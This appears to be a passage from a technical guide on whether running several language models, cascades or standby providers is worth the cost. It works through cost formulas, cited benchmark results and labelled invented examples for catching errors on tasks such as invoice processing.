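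Chen used 18 models released between March 2024 and February 2026 to estimate how much a buyer gains by switching to newer models. By the end of that period, a buyer who always switched to the best new model would have had one that was 33 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the best model of 2024. The gain was only 1 point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the older model already answered well. The lowest available cost per correct answer fell about 14-fold over the same period.

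The 33 points probably overstate the value of having several providers. The comparison is with a buyer who keeps one model for about two years, but the provider would often retire the model sooner. A buyer who stayed with one provider could also have upgraded and gained much of the same improvement. A better test would compare the best new model from any provider with the best new model from a single provider. Chen's formula also leaves out the cost of testing and integrating each new model. Chen calls the study observational, and it covers only one period of the market.

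A company can also have this option while running only one model on each invoice. It could keep a tested adapter for a second provider, along with that provider's answers to the graded questions. Switching would then be fairly quick, and the company would pay for only one answer per invoice, but it would have no second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

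## Calculating whether a mixed group is worth its cost

A company deciding whether to run several models on every invoice, or to keep a second provider in reserve, has to compare the cost of each arrangement with the mistakes or delays it would prevent. Testing a few hundred of its own tasks can sometimes rule out a mixed group before the company builds it, but showing that a group is worth its cost takes more work.

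### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the failure that the group should reduce, such as paying a wrong total, and estimate what one instance costs.
2. Draw a few hundred tasks at random from real work, have a person establish the right answers, and run every candidate model on them.
3. Find the accuracy of the best single model, a, and the all-wrong rate, β.
4. Calculate 1 − β − a, the most that any method of picking a member's answer could gain. If even that gain would be worth less than the group costs, stop.
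5. Otherwise, build the actual combination, with its real prompts and voting rule, and compare it with the best single model on fresh tasks.
6. Work out what the same money would achieve if the company spent it on more samples from the best model, a stronger model, better sources or a human check.

For the first step, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express every consequence of using a model in dollars. The expected cost of a task is then

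C + λ_L × (seconds of delay) + λ_E × (chance of an error) + λ_A × (chance of no answer),

where C is the price of the calls, and the other terms use what the company would pay to avoid one second of delay, one error and one unanswered task. As an example, they estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis. On their assumptions, about one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a malpractice payout of about $500,000, which gives $333 per error. This leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so the true cost is probably higher.

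### An upper limit on the gain

Chen's results for MATH-500 show how to calculate the limit in step 4. The best single model scored 0.836 and β was 0.052, so no method of picking among the models' answers could gain more than 1 − 0.052 − 0.836, or 11.2 percentage points. Because β is based on only 17 questions, a cautious designer would use the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.030, which raises the limit to 13.4 points.

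| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | β | Largest possible gain | Same, with the lower limit for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 11.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 9.6 points | 14.9 points |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

The science test seems to leave the most room for improvement, but lucky guesses among the options probably account for part of it.

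The 13.4-point figure accounts for chance variation in β but not in the best model's score. On MATH-500, the best model was wrong and some other model was right on 37 of 330 questions (11%). The upper end of a 95% interval for that share is about 15%, which is a safer figure.

Chen calls the calculation a $0 test because it reuses answers that someone has already graded. For a company without graded answers, the grading may be the main expense. The result also depends on future tasks resembling the sample. A limit calculated from a quiet month with few foreign invoices may be wrong for the rest of the year.

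The result is an upper limit on the gain, and the actual gain may be much smaller. The best router in Chen's earlier test achieved only about 9% of the possible gain. A small limit is therefore a good reason to stop, but a large one justifies only further testing.

### An invented cost example

Suppose a company calls its best model once per task and considers adding two other models. If the group raises accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, the gain in Chen's comparison of mixed groups with repeated samples, it will give 27 more correct answers per 1,000 tasks. The other figures in this example are invented. Two extra calls per task at $0.02 each cost $40 per 1,000 tasks. Integration costs $60,000 a year, which adds $60 per 1,000 tasks at one million tasks a year and $600 at 100,000. Each extra correct answer therefore costs about $3.70 at the higher volume and $23.70 at the lower one.

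Whether that is a good price depends on what an error costs. If g is the gain in accuracy, L the cost of an error, c the cost of the extra calls per task, F the yearly integration cost and N the number of tasks a year, the group pays for itself when

g × L > c + F/N.

| Cost of one error | Net benefit per 1,000 tasks, at 1,000,000 a year | Net benefit per 1,000 tasks, at 100,000 a year | Tasks a year needed to break even |
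|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | −$73 | −$613 | Never breaks even |
| $10 | $170 | −$370 | About 261,000 |
| $100 | $2,600 | $2,060 | About 22,600 |
| $10,000 | $269,900 | $269,360 | About 220 |

At $1 per error, avoiding 27 errors saves $27, but the extra calls cost $40, so the group loses money at any volume of work. At $10,000 per error, the cost of the group hardly matters, but a wrong estimate of the gain does. If the group turned out to be one percentage point less accurate than the best single model, it would cost the company an extra $100,000 per 1,000 tasks.

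Chen's 2.7-point gain was also measured against three samples of the best model, not one call. If prices were equal, a company that already pays for three samples could replace them with calls to three models at no extra cost per task. Its only added cost would be integration, at about $2.20 or $22.20 per additional correct answer. A company that makes one call per task would have to measure its own gain.

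Measuring such a gain takes more graded tasks than calculating the limit. If the group is right and the best single model wrong, or the reverse, on 10% of tasks, a company needs about 1,100 graded tasks for an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 2.7 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 tasks, it would probably get an inconclusive result.

### What else the money could buy

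Suppose a clerk charges $2 to check a task and always finds the right answer. At one million tasks a year, the group costs $100 per 1,000 tasks, which would pay for 50 checks. The clerk would have to find 27 errors in those 50 tasks to match the group, so more than half of the tasks selected for checking would have to be wrong. At 100,000 tasks a year, the group costs $640 per 1,000 tasks because the integration cost is spread over fewer tasks. That would pay for 320 checks, and the clerk would match the group if 8.4% of the selected tasks were wrong. If the model errs on 8% of tasks overall, even checking tasks at random would nearly match the group. Human checks are therefore a strong alternative at low volumes.

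A stronger model may also be a better purchase. Zellinger and Thomson compared large models with cascades on difficult mathematics problems and found that a large model alone often did better once an error cost as little as $0.10. They advise using the most powerful model available when automating meaningful work. But the result depended on how well the smaller model's uncertainty predicted its errors. With Llama 3.1 405B as the smaller model, the cascade stayed ahead at error costs of up to $10,000, even though Llama did comparatively poorly alone.

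*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) fixed the budget instead of the cost of an error. With a pool of eight models and five benchmarks, cascades of up to two models beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, depending on the benchmark and the measure of confidence. Allowing three to five models added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing.

Part of the larger gain probably comes from spending money that would go unused with a single model. If one model costs $1 per 1,000 tasks and the next costs $10, a company with a budget of $5 per 1,000 tasks can use only the cheaper one for every task, but a cascade can send some tasks to the more expensive one. A company that can afford the best model for every task should compare a mixed group with that model.

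If errors come mainly from missing facts, better sources may reduce them more than either option. In the search experiment described earlier, models with accurate search results did far better than models without search. Taking more samples is the easiest alternative to test because it needs no new integration. Running the best model five times on the graded tasks will show whether it helps.

### Designs that cost less than a full group

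A company can limit the cost by using the second model or provider for only part of the work. The table continues the invented example, assuming each call costs $0.02.

| Design | Extra running cost per 1,000 tasks | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two more models on every task | $40 | Errors that most members make |
| A second model on 20% of tasks | $4 | Errors on the other tasks, and errors that both models make |
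| Two members, with disagreements sent to a clerk | $20, plus the clerk's time | Errors that both members make |
| A standby provider, tested on 1% of tasks | $0.20 | All the main model's errors |

Each of these designs still needs at least one more integration. At 100,000 tasks a year, the full group's extra calls cost $4,000 and its integration costs $60,000, so making fewer calls saves very little. Selective use saves more at high volumes or when calls are expensive.

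### Second opinions on uncertain cases

*GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) tested using a second model for only some screenshots when an agent that operates a computer must find the right place to click. The first model picks a point on the full screenshot, then picks again from an enlarged view of the area around it. If the two points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise, a second model goes through the same two steps, and a rule chooses between the answers.

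| Benchmark | Requests sent to the second model | Gain with this rule | Average gain with the same number of calls at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 390 of 1,581 | 1.52 points | 0.28 points |
| OSWorld-G-Refined | 97 of 510 | 1.96 points | 0.22 points |
| UI-Vision | 1,728 of 5,479 | 2.56 points | 0.69 points |

The second model was weaker than the first on all three benchmarks, so it helped by being right on some requests the first got wrong. On ScreenSpot-Pro, also consulting it about the accepted answers would have lost six correct ones. Both models came from the same developer, so the gains show the value of choosing when to consult the second model but don't show whether mixing developers helps.

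*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* tested a method that combines models from two developers. Each question went to Gemini three times, and to Claude only if the three answers differed, as they did for 207 of 1,001 questions. Accuracy was 1.43 percentage points higher than in the best Gemini run, a gain of about 14 questions. The Claude calls cost about $50, much less than the three rounds of Gemini calls. A company that previously made one Gemini call per question would therefore spend more on the two extra Gemini rounds needed to find disagreements than on the Claude calls.

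### Why confident errors escape

A model that learned the old tax rate will answer 590 every time. Because its answers agree, the program never queries a second model. Sending every invoice to the second model would expose the mistake only if that model had learned the new rate. Otherwise it would answer 590 too.

The measured results contain many such errors. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the first model made 274 errors, and 117 of them passed as confident answers. In 113 of those 117, both of its points were wrong. In the video test, the best Gemini run got about 330 questions wrong, but Claude received only 207 questions in all, so at least 123 of the wrong answers must have been unanimous.

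A company can instead select cases by what is at stake. If it runs a second model on every invoice above $10,000, large invoices will get a second check even when the first model is confident but wrong. It can also send a random 1% or 2% of the confident cases to a person to estimate how many errors go undetected, including those that both models make.

Another option is to have the second model read the first model's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) scores an answer by how unlikely its tokens are according to a second model. The score would be 2 if the second model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 50 if it gave every token 0.02. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the score came from the first model's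 own uncertainty.

Using a second model to score how probable the first model's answer is can catch a confident error, and it takes little compute because the second model generates no text. But the seven models tested were small open ones, and many providers do not supply the probabilities this method needs. It also fails when the second model shares the mistake, because that model then gives the wrong answer a high probability.

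### How good the signal has to be

Using a weak signal of uncertainty to choose which cases to send to a larger model is hardly better than choosing them at random. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a very small model was right on 49.5% of questions, and a somewhat larger one on 67.5%. Sending the 20% of questions with the most uncertain answers to the larger model raised accuracy to 53.9%, compared with 53.0% for a random 20%. A signal based on reordering the answer options raised it to 56.7%, but required running the small model again on every question.

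Even a good signal can select the wrong cases if it mainly detects questions that are hard for both models. Bouchard derives a formula for this. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. Let A₁ be the chance that the first model's confidence is higher on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, and let A₂ be the same chance for the second model's right and wrong answers, still using the first model's confidence. Averaged over all possible shares of questions sent on, the advantage over random selection is

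a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the models are right on 80% and 90% of questions, and A₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence doesn't predict the second model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the advantage is 4.8 points. If A₂ is also 0.8, the advantage falls to 2.1 points, because many of the questions sent on are ones the second model also gets wrong.

*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of models that label words in text, recommends choosing a second model by its accuracy on the first model's errors. In the earlier test on 1,000 invoices, C was right on 55 of A's 80 errors and B on 20, so by that measure C is the better partner for A.

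### Two members and a person

For every 1,000 invoices, using A and C costs the company $20 for the extra calls and $300 for a clerk to settle 150 disagreements at $2 each. Errors fall from 80 to 25, so each error avoided costs about $5.80, excluding integration costs. With A and B, the calls and 50 disagreements cost $120 and errors fall to 60, so each error avoided costs $6.00. The cost per error avoided is similar, but A and C prevent almost three times as many errors, so the company should choose them if errors are expensive.

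Requiring agreement can leave people with much more work than this. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that checks answers to very hard exam questions. Working alone, it approved 105 of 185 answers, 9 of which disagreed with the answer key. When two other AI checkers also had to approve, only 67 answers passed, 2 of which disagreed with the key. A person would have had to deal with the other 118. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the key, since a panel of four AI judges could not settle at least three of the nine.

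Some cases can go straight to a person without being run through a second model. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, let the smaller models in a cascade decline to answer, not only the last one. On average, this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while the rate of unanswered questions rose by 4.1%. Early abstention works because the models' errors are correlated, so a smaller model's uncertainty helps predict when the larger one would also decline.

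### A provider on standby

A standby provider answers only when the main one is down, so it reduces delays but not wrong answers in normal operation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the main provider is down 1% of the time and that keeping a tested standby costs $20,000 a year. At one million tasks a year, outages affect 10,000 tasks, so the standby pays for itself if each delayed task costs more than $2. At 100,000 tasks a year, the threshold is $20. If half of the outages also take down the standby because both providers depend on the same network, both thresholds double.

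The standby may also be less accurate. If it errs on 12% of tasks and the main model on 8%, using it for 1% of the year raises the overall error rate by 0.04 points. For a particular task, waiting for the main provider to return is better if the delay costs less than 4% of the cost of an error. If an error costs $1, that threshold is $0.04, so the company should nearly always switch. The threshold rises to $400 when an error costs $10,000, and many tasks could then wait.
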